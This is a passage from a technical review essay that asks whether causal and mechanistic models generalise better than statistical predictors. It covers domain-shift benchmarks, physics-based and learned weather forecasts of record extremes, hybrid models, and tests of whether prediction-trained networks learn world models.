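| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
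| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Group DRO trains a network to do well on its worst training group, and risk extrapolation penalises differences in error between environments. With three of the five methods, the arguably causal columns did slightly better than the full set, so more columns aren't always better. But the differences are about one percentage point or less, and boosted trees with every column still gave the best result. The strictly causal columns did worst with every method. These results probably understate how well the two invariance methods can do, because Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random choices of settings, and these methods depend heavily on the penalty weight. Nastl and Hardt tuned each method over 50 trials and still found no gain.

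The evidence that hidden causes explain the real data is weaker than the simulations suggest. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much information the environment adds about the outcome once the other columns are known, and got 2.1 for the food-stamp task. But whether a household receives food stamps is a yes-or-no question, so the true value can't exceed one bit. The estimate must be far off, and most of their other figures for this quantity have the same problem. Even an accurate figure wouldn't distinguish a hidden cause from a change in the target's own mechanism. For example, states have different rules about who can receive food stamps, so the same household could qualify in one state and be refused in another.

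Causes can also differ in strength between places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes seem to have helped pupils in Tennessee much more than pupils in California, and that social scientists generally don't expect causal relations to be universal. Their simpler explanation for the success of the full set of features is that the domains may mostly contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome everywhere, the best predictor in one domain is the best in all of them, and there is no reason to leave any features out.

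Machlanski and colleagues explain in their reply why the causal advice failed on these data, but their explanation doesn't justify the advice. They fault Nastl and Hardt for including causal columns without checking that each one's relation to the target was stable. But someone who has data from enough domains to check this can select the stable columns directly, whether or not they are causes. Without such data, they have to rely on labels like Nastl and Hardt's, which were based on a serious reading of the research and still didn't identify stable columns. Machlanski and colleagues also accept that good performance in new domains depends on more than which features are chosen, and they warn that a well-recorded symptom can be more useful than a badly recorded cause.

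### What kind of shift would favour causes?

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the causal predictor wins. The outcome is:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features with weights b, and s is 1 in training. The predictor with every feature did better when s was also 1 in the test, but the predictor with x alone did better when s was −1, which reversed the non-causal features' relationship to the outcome.

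Suppose b·r and the noise each have variance 1 and x is independent of r. With plenty of training data, the equation gives a squared error of 1 + (1 − s)² with every feature and 1 + s² with x alone, so x alone predicts better only if the change brings s below 1/2.

| s in the test | x alone | All features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

The extra features help until their relation to y has lost half its strength. But the simulation is an odd illustration of causality, because if the equation is a structural causal model, r is also a cause of y, and changing s changes the mechanism that produces y. The simulation therefore shows that dropping features helps when their relation to the outcome will reverse, whether or not they are causes.

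Nastl and Hardt also ran simulations in which they shifted the target, its causes, its effects or the hidden causes by varying amounts. The full set of features predicted best unless the shift was large and affected only the target's effects, in which case the causal features predicted best.

Researchers in image recognition had already had a similar debate. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets, because researchers had been comparing their methods under inconsistent conditions. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the methods designed for new domains on all seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method designed for new domains is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. This matters because there is no data from a truly new domain to tune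 on.

Most of these image datasets don't contain the kind of shift that should favour a causal method. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the test images in one popular benchmark were taken several years after the training images, with no reversal of the misleading correlations. The exception in DomainBed is ColoredMNIST, the full version of the misleading-colour task that Kamath and colleagues analysed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods had high accuracy in the two domains where colour suggested the correct label and poor accuracy in the one where the correlation was reversed. When the researchers added another domain with reversed colours, the worst accuracy came much closer to the typical accuracy.

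Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, give a condition for a useful benchmark. It can reliably reward causal features only if the non-causal correlations reverse in the new domain or become much weaker relative to the noise. A typical sign that this hasn't happened is "accuracy on the line", in which models that do better in the familiar domain also do better in the new one. If a clue such as a grassy background helped in training but did enough harm in the test, the models that relied on it most would score higher in the familiar domain and lower in the new one.

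In a later audit, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) found that most leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line, which makes them poor tests of whether a method resists misleading correlations. Harmful shifts do occur in real data, however. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found several datasets in which models with better accuracy in the familiar domain did worse in the new one. Averages can hide this pattern. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples that show it, and some of the groups they found made up more than half of a test set. Such a search tends to find something, so the size of the groups matters more than the fact that they exist.

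This defence carries some risk of circularity, because causal features are almost certain to do better if the only tests that count are those where relying on non-causal features hurts performance. But a test of whether a method can resist a misleading correlation has to include one. The benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues recommend suit that purpose, while Nastl and Hardt's tasks are better evidence of how much this ability helps when a model moves to another region or another group of patients. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to find tests that are both realistic and demanding.

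Newer research has mostly tried to explain why ordinary methods do so well. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Reddy, Verma and colleagues, 2026) argues that boosted trees have an advantage on tabular data because they implicitly identify groups of cases that behave like separate environments. On this account, a good predictor learns how the relation between inputs and outcome differs between groups, whereas an invariance method is designed to remove those differences.

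### Two hospital cases

Nastl and Hardt say it is now up to supporters of causal methods to provide real benchmarks where those methods succeed, and they suggest two places to look. One is a study that trained models on patient records from 2001 and 2002 in MIMIC-III, a hospital database, and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models stayed surprisingly accurate if experts had first grouped different entries for the same bodily quantity into a single variable.

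The experts chose a better level of description, grouping the variables so that a new name for the same blood test no longer looked like a new variable. The result might count as a success for causal knowledge, because the grouped variables are closer to what affects a patient, but the experts didn't remove the columns that weren't causes.

In the other case, researchers used data from 78 US hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients had a low enough risk of dying to be treated at home. In such data, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals sent these patients to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk. If a model recommended home treatment because of their lower death rate, they would lose the care that had lowered it.

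Restricting the model to causal input features wouldn't have prevented this mistake. Asthma is a cause of death from pneumonia, so it would have stayed in the model, along with its misleading association. To predict what would happen at home, someone would have to include the treatment in the model, estimate its effect and calculate the risk without it.

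## Do models built on physical mechanisms hold up better in unprecedented conditions?

Weather forecasters know the main equations that govern the atmosphere, whereas nobody has a complete model of how treatment affects pneumonia patients. Forecasters also have decades of data and can compare mechanistic and statistical forecasts of the same weather every day. Because the weather keeps breaking records, they can test both kinds of model in unprecedented conditions.

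### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each one. The laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy determine how fast each of these quantities is changing. The model multiplies the rates of change by a short time step, adds the results to the current values and repeats:

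next state ≈ current state + time step × rate of change

A ten-day weather forecast takes more than a thousand time steps. The models use simplified formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a grid box, so even they aren't based purely on physics.

A learned model uses a neural network instead of the equations. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts the weather six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. It then uses its own prediction as input to forecast further ahead. DeepMind trained it to minimise squared error on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. A learned model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. It contains no physical laws, but it depends on them indirectly, because physics-based models help to produce its training data and usually its starting state.

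### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The researchers found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 for each land grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, roughly the learned models' training period. Anything beyond those values in 2020 counted as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

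Over all the weather of 2020, two of the three learned models, GraphCast and FuXi, predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it describes), and all three predicted wind more accurately at nearly all lead times. But HRES had lower errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, with the largest advantage in forecasts for the next few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

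The learned models mostly forecast too little heat in hot records and too little cold in cold ones, and the shortfall grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues say the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. HRES showed much less of this bias. The researchers say this is because a neural network interpolates between weather patterns it has already seen, whereas physical laws also apply beyond the old record.

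Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) make this argument more generally in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*. A neural network, like the blend of models in the gearbox contest, may predict almost anything where it has no data. Any guarantee about such regions needs an extra assumption, such as a physical equation.

Testing forecasts only on events chosen by their outcome can reward bad forecasts, a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicts record heat every day will look accurate if we check only the days when a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had lower errors, and it also did better when they counted both false alarms and missed records.

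### Is there really a cap?

The growing shortfall is weaker evidence of a cap than it seems. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, show that even a perfect forecast of the average falls short when we look only at extreme days. Suppose the old record is 40°C, and the best anyone can say about tomorrow's temperature is that it follows a bell curve with a mean of 39°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. The correct average forecast is 39°C. Over many such days, the errors would be:

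| Days selected | Average temperature on those days | Error of the 39°C forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40°C | 40.5°C | −1.5°C |
| Above 41°C | 41.4°C | −2.4°C |
| Above 42°C | 42.3°C | −3.3°C |

The shortfall grows almost in a straight line, although this forecast has no cap.

HRES is a single run that follows one possible future, so Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing it with forecasts of the average is unfair. This difference can't fully explain HRES's success, because a random pick from the possible futures would fall just as far short, on average, as those forecasts do on days selected for record heat. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was warmer than the ensemble's average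 in more than 80% of heat records, whereas a random pick would be warmer about half the time. Either HRES has information that the ensemble lacks, or it shares some of its biases with the data used to check it.

Shared biases are a real possibility, because there isn't a thermometer in every grid cell. Researchers check forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather, and there is more than one. Following the usual practice, Zhang and colleagues checked the main versions of the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, which is its estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and checked every model against both. These are the typical errors of two-day forecasts on the 2020 records, in °C for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind:

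| Records | HRES, checked against ERA5 | GraphCast, checked against ERA5 | HRES, checked against HRES analysis | GraphCast, checked against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For temperature, each model had lower errors than the other when the reference was the one it was built around. The ranking also reversed on heat records that both models had forecast, so Zhang and colleagues' check for the forecaster's dilemma doesn't settle which model is better. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES's analysis, and HRES did better, but this table suggests that HRES would have an advantage with that reference. Their case is stronger for wind, where HRES had lower errors on observed records with either reference.

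### Newer learned models

Leonardo Olivetti, an AI weather forecasting researcher who wasn't involved in the study, calls the three learned models an "older generation" (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Each gives a single forecast, while newer models produce an ensemble of possible forecasts. Zhang and colleagues expected the newer models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they learn from the same historical data. By October 2026, two teams had tested this expectation, and it was mostly wrong for heat.

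Wessel and colleagues compared how well ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, forecast heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts. The figure was 11–21% for WeatherGen and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. On 19 July 2022, when temperatures in Britain first reached 40°C, London was hotter than every physics-based forecast made 36 or 12 hours ahead. The learned models had given substantial probability to temperatures close to the actual one.

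The learned models didn't achieve this by forecasting records all the time. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so it penalises false alarms as well as misses. For heat records three days ahead, with HRES's analysis as the reference, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. With ERA5 as the reference, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble scored better on records at some lead times. But when the researchers checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again scored better, by 7–19%.

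The physics-based ensemble's main fault was overconfidence, because its 50 forecasts were too similar to one another. A simple statistical correction, fitted to the ensemble's past errors, cut the share of records missed entirely to 9–16%, though partly by predicting records too often. A model based on the equations of the atmosphere can evidently still give a poor estimate of how uncertain its forecasts are.

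Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind. With ERA5 as the reference, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on temperature records at every lead time from two to ten days. For heat, their advantage grew as the threshold rose further above the old record. At a threshold two standard deviations above the record (based on year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum), the learned models' two-day forecasts scored 55–62% better.

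Only 28 cases in the year were that hot, counting each grid cell and time separately, and most of the improvement came from cases that were less hot. The physics-based ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times too often. On the 28 hot cases, WeatherNext 2 did about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. The results therefore show that learned models are good at avoiding false alarms about extreme heat, but provide little evidence of how well they predict it when it occurs.

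Three of the four learned ensembles beat the physics-based one on wind records, but two of them lost that advantage for the most extreme winds at longer lead times. The fourth, a reduced version of GenCast (the model behind WeatherGen), did 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble even at a two-day lead time.

Learned models have similarly mixed results on tropical cyclones. Earlier ones predicted the storms' tracks better than physics-based models did, but underestimated the intensity of the strongest storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but still underestimated their peak winds.

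### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the largest amount for its region in the training data of two machine-learning weather models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that both models still forecast the rain up to eight days ahead. They had learned from similar storms elsewhere, which the paper calls "translocation".

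A local record is therefore a weak test of extrapolation. Britain first reached 40°C in 2022, but the training data for a global weather model already included such temperatures from elsewhere. A harder test removes every example of an extreme from the training data, wherever it happened. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites one such experiment, in which a learned model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones couldn't forecast Category 5 storms, the most intense type. This is better evidence of a limit on extrapolation than the results on local records, though it concerns one model and one kind of weather.

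The limit may not apply to every learned model. The same paper describes StormGen, which generates artificial rainstorms. When its developers withheld the longest and most intense storms from training, it still produced storms in that range. But generating a plausible storm is easier than predicting which real storm will become extreme, so this result doesn't show that a learned model could have forecast the withheld storms.

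### Adding a learned part to known equations

Forecasters don't have to choose between equations and data. A hybrid model uses known equations for part of the system and learns the rest:

dx/dt = f_known(x) + f_learned(x)

Here x is the state of the system and dx/dt is its rate of change. Suppose the body removes a drug at a rate of 0.3x per hour, where x is the amount left, but a standard model uses 0.2x. After ten hours, the model predicts that 13.5% of the dose remains, but the true figure is 5%. A hybrid model can keep the −0.2x term and learn the missing −0.1x from patients' measurements.

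Engineers combine mechanistic and data-driven models in other ways. *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) gives the example of a bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow. Fixed equations account for all the material entering and leaving the tank, and a learned function supplies only the cells' growth rate. Other hybrids correct a mechanistic model's final output, as the statistical correction to ECMWF's ensemble does, or switch between models depending on conditions.

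The results for hybrid weather models are promising but limited. NeuralGCM calculates large-scale air movements from physical equations and learns the effects of smaller processes. In Wessel and colleagues' additional tests, on temperatures about 1.5 kilometres up, it beat the physics-based ensemble for most levels of heat, but its advantage on records was too small to rule out chance. In another hybrid, a learned global model (Pangu-Weather) supplied the conditions at the edges of a detailed physics-based model of one region. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports that this combination gave useful forecasts of the heaviest rain in the North China floods of July 2023 up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physics-based global model supplied those conditions, but this is only one event. *WP-MIP* (2026) describes a project supported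 by the World Meteorological Organization that is collecting forecasts from physics-based, learned and hybrid models to compare them more systematically.

### When the known part is wrong

Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, tested what happens when the known equations are incomplete. They wanted to predict how a system responds to an intervention, such as a push or a dose of a drug, so they gave the intervention its own known and learned parts:

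dx/dt = f_known(x) + f_learned(x) + [g_known(x) + g_learned(x)] × intervention

Training a hybrid model's equations and neural network together can produce a model that relies entirely on the network. Meir and colleagues therefore fixed the equations first and then trained the network to correct them.

In their first experiment, the real system was a simulated thick rod swinging from one end, while the known equations described a pendulum with all its mass at a single point. A constant twisting force of 10 to 12 units acted on the rod in training, and one of 12.5 to 13.5 units in the out-of-distribution test. The model with only the known equations did worst in both conditions. The hybrid and a purely learned model did about equally well in-distribution. Both got worse under the stronger forces, but the hybrid's performance dropped less.

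The equations-only model's poor results must come from the values used for length and mass, which a separate neural network estimated from the start of each swing. Meir and colleagues instead blame the model's incomplete physics, but its equations could have described the rod perfectly, because a point-mass pendulum with a suitable length and mass moves exactly like a rod. For example, a rod 4.25 metres long with a radius of 2.25 metres swings like a point mass 3.43 metres from the pivot. The experiment is still a warning that a mechanism of the right form can predict badly with the wrong values.

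The second experiment tests an incomplete mechanism more directly. An anaesthetist must choose a dose of propofol that produces the right concentration in the patient's brain. The known equations came from a model based on 24 healthy adults, which is less reliable for very old or very heavy patients. A more accurate model, based on about 1,000 people, stood in for the real body. Meir and colleagues simulated how 12,155 real hospital patients would respond, using each patient's age, sex, weight and height. They trained the networks only on patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or less, then compared how close each method came to the best dose.

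| Patients | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training group | learned only | known equations only |
| Over 60 or BMI over 30 | hybrid | known equations only |
| Over 60 and BMI over 30 | hybrid | learned only |

In the first two groups, using the incomplete mechanism was worse than using none. The mechanism had built-in errors, whereas the neural network could learn the right doses directly from the data. In the same way, a predictor with measurements taken ten hours after a dose could learn that 5% of the drug remains without knowing how fast the body removes it. Similarly, Lucas's warning that fitted relations can fail when policy changes does not justify trusting whichever economic mechanism is available.

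The incomplete mechanism beat the purely learned model only in the third group, which was furthest from the training data. This comparison somewhat favours the mechanism, because its equations were based on data from 24 adults aged 26 to 81, whereas the neural network's training data included no patients over 60.

The hybrid also had an easier task than it would in a real hospital. The simulated body had the same three compartments as the known equations, so the hybrid only had to correct details within a structure that was already right. Outside its training range, a hybrid's learned part is as unreliable as any other neural network. The known equations can keep the hybrid's predictions reasonable there only if they describe most of what happens, which is hard to check without data from those conditions.

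## Can a system trained only to predict learn the mechanism by itself?

Two of the learned weather models forecast record rain in Dubai days ahead without being given any physical equations. Perhaps a network that predicts well enough, in enough different conditions, has to learn the mechanism. If so, a good enough statistical predictor would also be a mechanistic model, and the choice between the two would matter much less. One theorem supports this idea under demanding assumptions, but experiments on planetary orbits show that a network can predict accurately without seeming to learn the mechanism.

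### Reading a causal model off an agent's bets

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This is the converse of the invariance argument, which gives a reason why causal models help under shifts. They measure decisions by regret, which is how much worse the agent does on average than the best possible policy.

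The proof shows how an observer could recover the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a closed room contains a switch and a light, and the agent wins a point for guessing correctly whether the light is on.

1. Someone sets the switch to "on" and tells the agent, which bets that the light is on. This reveals only that the light is on more than half the time.
2. Now someone sets the switch to "on" with probability q, and otherwise turns the light off directly. The agent knows q. If p is the chance that the light is on when the switch is set to "on", the overall chance is q × p.
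3. The observer lowers q until the agent changes its bet. An optimal agent does so when q × p = 0.5. If the change comes at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8.
4. The observer repeats this with the switch set to "off". The agent now bets that the light is off, so the alternative is to turn the light on directly. If the bet changes at q = 2/3, the light is on 25% of the time.

Setting the switch raises the light's chance of being on from 25% to 80%, so the switch affects the light. With more variables, the observer changes one at a time and holds the others fixed.

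The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decisions don't affect the environment. This covers prediction but not driving a car, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.
- No single policy is best in every environment.
- The agent does well under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it can't see. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as fixing it or adding 2 to it.
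- The observer knows the variables and what the agent is trying to achieve.

Finely balanced environments, in which a cause happens to make no difference to the agent's average score, are also exceptions. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may not be recovered.

The theorem depends mostly on its assumption about interventions. An agent that responds correctly to every intervention already contains the results of every experiment an investigator might run. A huge table listing the best decision for each shift would also meet the theorem's conditions. The proof shows that someone could extract a causal model from the agent's policy, but not that any part of the agent stores one or reasons with it.

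Predicting well on one distribution doesn't imply that a system has learned the mechanism. If the switch and the light are usually on together, the switch might control the light, or a light sensor might control the switch. As with the chain and the fork, the records alone can't show which. A network could therefore predict the light from the switch as well as possible and still have no information about what happens when someone flips the switch. The theorem also doesn't apply to Nastl and Hardt's comparisons, where ordinary predictors coped with a few naturally occurring shifts, far less than the theorem requires.

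### Agents with long-term goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that act on their environment and can pursue many goals in it. Here the world model is a list of transition probabilities, the chances of each next state given every current state and action.

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a robot has to press an unreliable button 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals: the button works at most 30 times, or it works more than 30 times. A competent robot picks the likelier goal. By varying the threshold until the robot's choice changes, an observer can estimate how often the button works. The error in each estimated probability is at most:

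√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate compared with an optimal agent. If P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. An agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model, because it can choose the action most likely to work without estimating its probability of success.

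Richens and colleagues tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This kind of world model can leave out causal relations. For example, it might give the probability of every combination of switch and light states after each action without showing which one controls the other. An agent therefore needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals in a familiar environment than to cope with a changed environment. The original proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption and extends the result to less general agents.

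### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on only one kind of data, 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the planets' next positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had also learned this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, training it a little further to output forces instead of positions. Given the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

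The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force in 10,000 other systems. To summarise its predictions, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. Symbolic regression on the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's formula all five times.

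A planet's orbit around a heavy star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the strength of the force can't be worked out from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true forces from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to be found. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals both masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

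The five formulas are weaker evidence for another of the paper's claims, that the network behaves as if different laws hold in different galaxies. Each "galaxy" was another random sample of predictions from the same fine-tuned network. Bad predictions may have made the formula search unstable.

### The inductive bias probe

A network might fail at forces and still have learned most of the mechanism, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some functions rather than others when the data allow several. Suppose a network trained on games of Othello, a board game, keeps track of the board. If it then learns a new fact about one position, it should apply that fact to every other sequence of moves that leads to the same position. The inductive bias probe, which isn't a probe in the usual sense of a small classifier, checks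 this in five steps:

1. Choose a candidate world model that assigns a state to every input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and collect 100 labelled inputs.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with 100 datasets, each with new random labels.
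5. Calculate how often inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and how often inputs with different states get different predictions.

Both calculations are necessary because a network that always predicts 1 would make the same prediction for identical states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the two scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For orbits, where states vary continuously, they compare the network's predictions with those of a method that is given the true state. The orbit network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

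They also tested networks on Othello and on a much simpler task, in which a marker moves left or right along a line of five positions. The table shows two of the five types of network.

| Network | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
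| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

More than 99% of the pretrained networks' top predictions were legal moves. But pretraining on Othello didn't make the transformer treat identical boards more alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart.

Predicting legal moves doesn't always require knowing the whole board, because different boards can allow the same moves. All five types of network treated such boards more alike than boards with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong in places but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

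Richens and Everitt cite an earlier experiment that seems to conflict with this. Researchers found a representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello, and when they altered it, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Both findings can be true if the network uses this representation for its original task but relies on something else when it learns a new one.

It is also unclear how much a low score matters in practice. When the new task was to say which player had more tiles, the transformer was right 96% of the time with pretraining and 75% without it, so pretraining had evidently taught it something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores adapt better to such tasks, but their tables imply the opposite. They report the correlations without signs, and when these are recalculated from the tables, the correlation between score and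 accuracy is negative for all three tasks and reaches −0.96 for one, largely because an untrained network with an extreme score did badly.

In a small additional test, three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received 450 positions from each of five orbits, with the true force at ten of them. The prompt didn't say that these numbers were forces. The models' estimates for the other positions were mostly poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they probably either failed to recognise that it applied or got the arithmetic wrong.

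### Kepler's method and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the orbit network's failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the task, and made three changes.

The first change was to use continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens with random starting values, so the network had to learn from the data which tokens were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, as the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token had an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network can't accurately calculate a planet's distance from the sun.

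With continuous coordinates, small errors also built up when the network predicted several steps ahead, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens for every dataset size they tried.

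Even then, the network didn't represent forces accurately until they also shortened its context window, the number of past positions it could use. Newton's method needs only two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (time step)² × GM × current / distance³

M is the sun's mass, and the last term is the pull of gravity. Suppose GM = 1, the time step is 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The formula gives its next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Kepler's method would instead fit an ellipse to all the past positions and continue along it, without calculating a force.

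Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to read both kinds of quantity from the network's internal state. The table gives approximate values of R².

| Past positions available | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A long window favours ellipses because fitting an ellipse to many positions is less sensitive to noise. If every coordinate is off by about 0.1, then "2 × current − previous" is off by about 0.22, whereas an ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out most of the errors. With only two positions there is little to average, and the network has to compute how sharply the path bends, which depends on the force.

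On familiar orbits, the network with the long window predicted future positions more accurately, even though its forces were less accurate. In Shmueli's analysis of noisy data, a false model can likewise predict better than a true one.

Out of distribution, the force-based network might instead predict better than the one that fits ellipses. If a spacecraft fires its engine, its earlier positions belong to a different ellipse and would cause errors in a network that fits all 100 positions. A network that calculates forces needs only two positions from after the engine stops. Liu and colleagues speculate that mechanistic models would do better in radically new conditions, but they don't report a test. Their force-based network would still have trouble with a heavier sun, because GM was 1 in every training orbit.

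### Did the researchers give the answer away?

Liu and colleagues call their three choices minimal because none involves gravity. That seems fair for the continuous coordinates and the noise, which would suit almost any physical measurement. But they chose a window of two because they knew that, in Newton's mechanics, a planet's current position and velocity determine its next move, and two positions are enough to estimate both. Someone studying an unknown system wouldn't know the right length. Picking the most accurate predictor wouldn't reveal it either, because in this case that would have led to the long window and the ellipses.

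The accurate reading of the force is also less surprising than it looks. Rearranging Newton's formula gives:

pull of gravity ≈ (2 × current − previous − next) / (time step)²

If a network holds the last two positions and predicts the next one correctly, a linear probe can recover the horizontal and vertical parts of the force by adding and subtracting these positions, whatever method the network used. Liu and colleagues didn't check whether altering the network's representation of the force changed its predictions, which would have been a better test of whether the network uses the force.

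### Tests of other networks in 2025 and 2026

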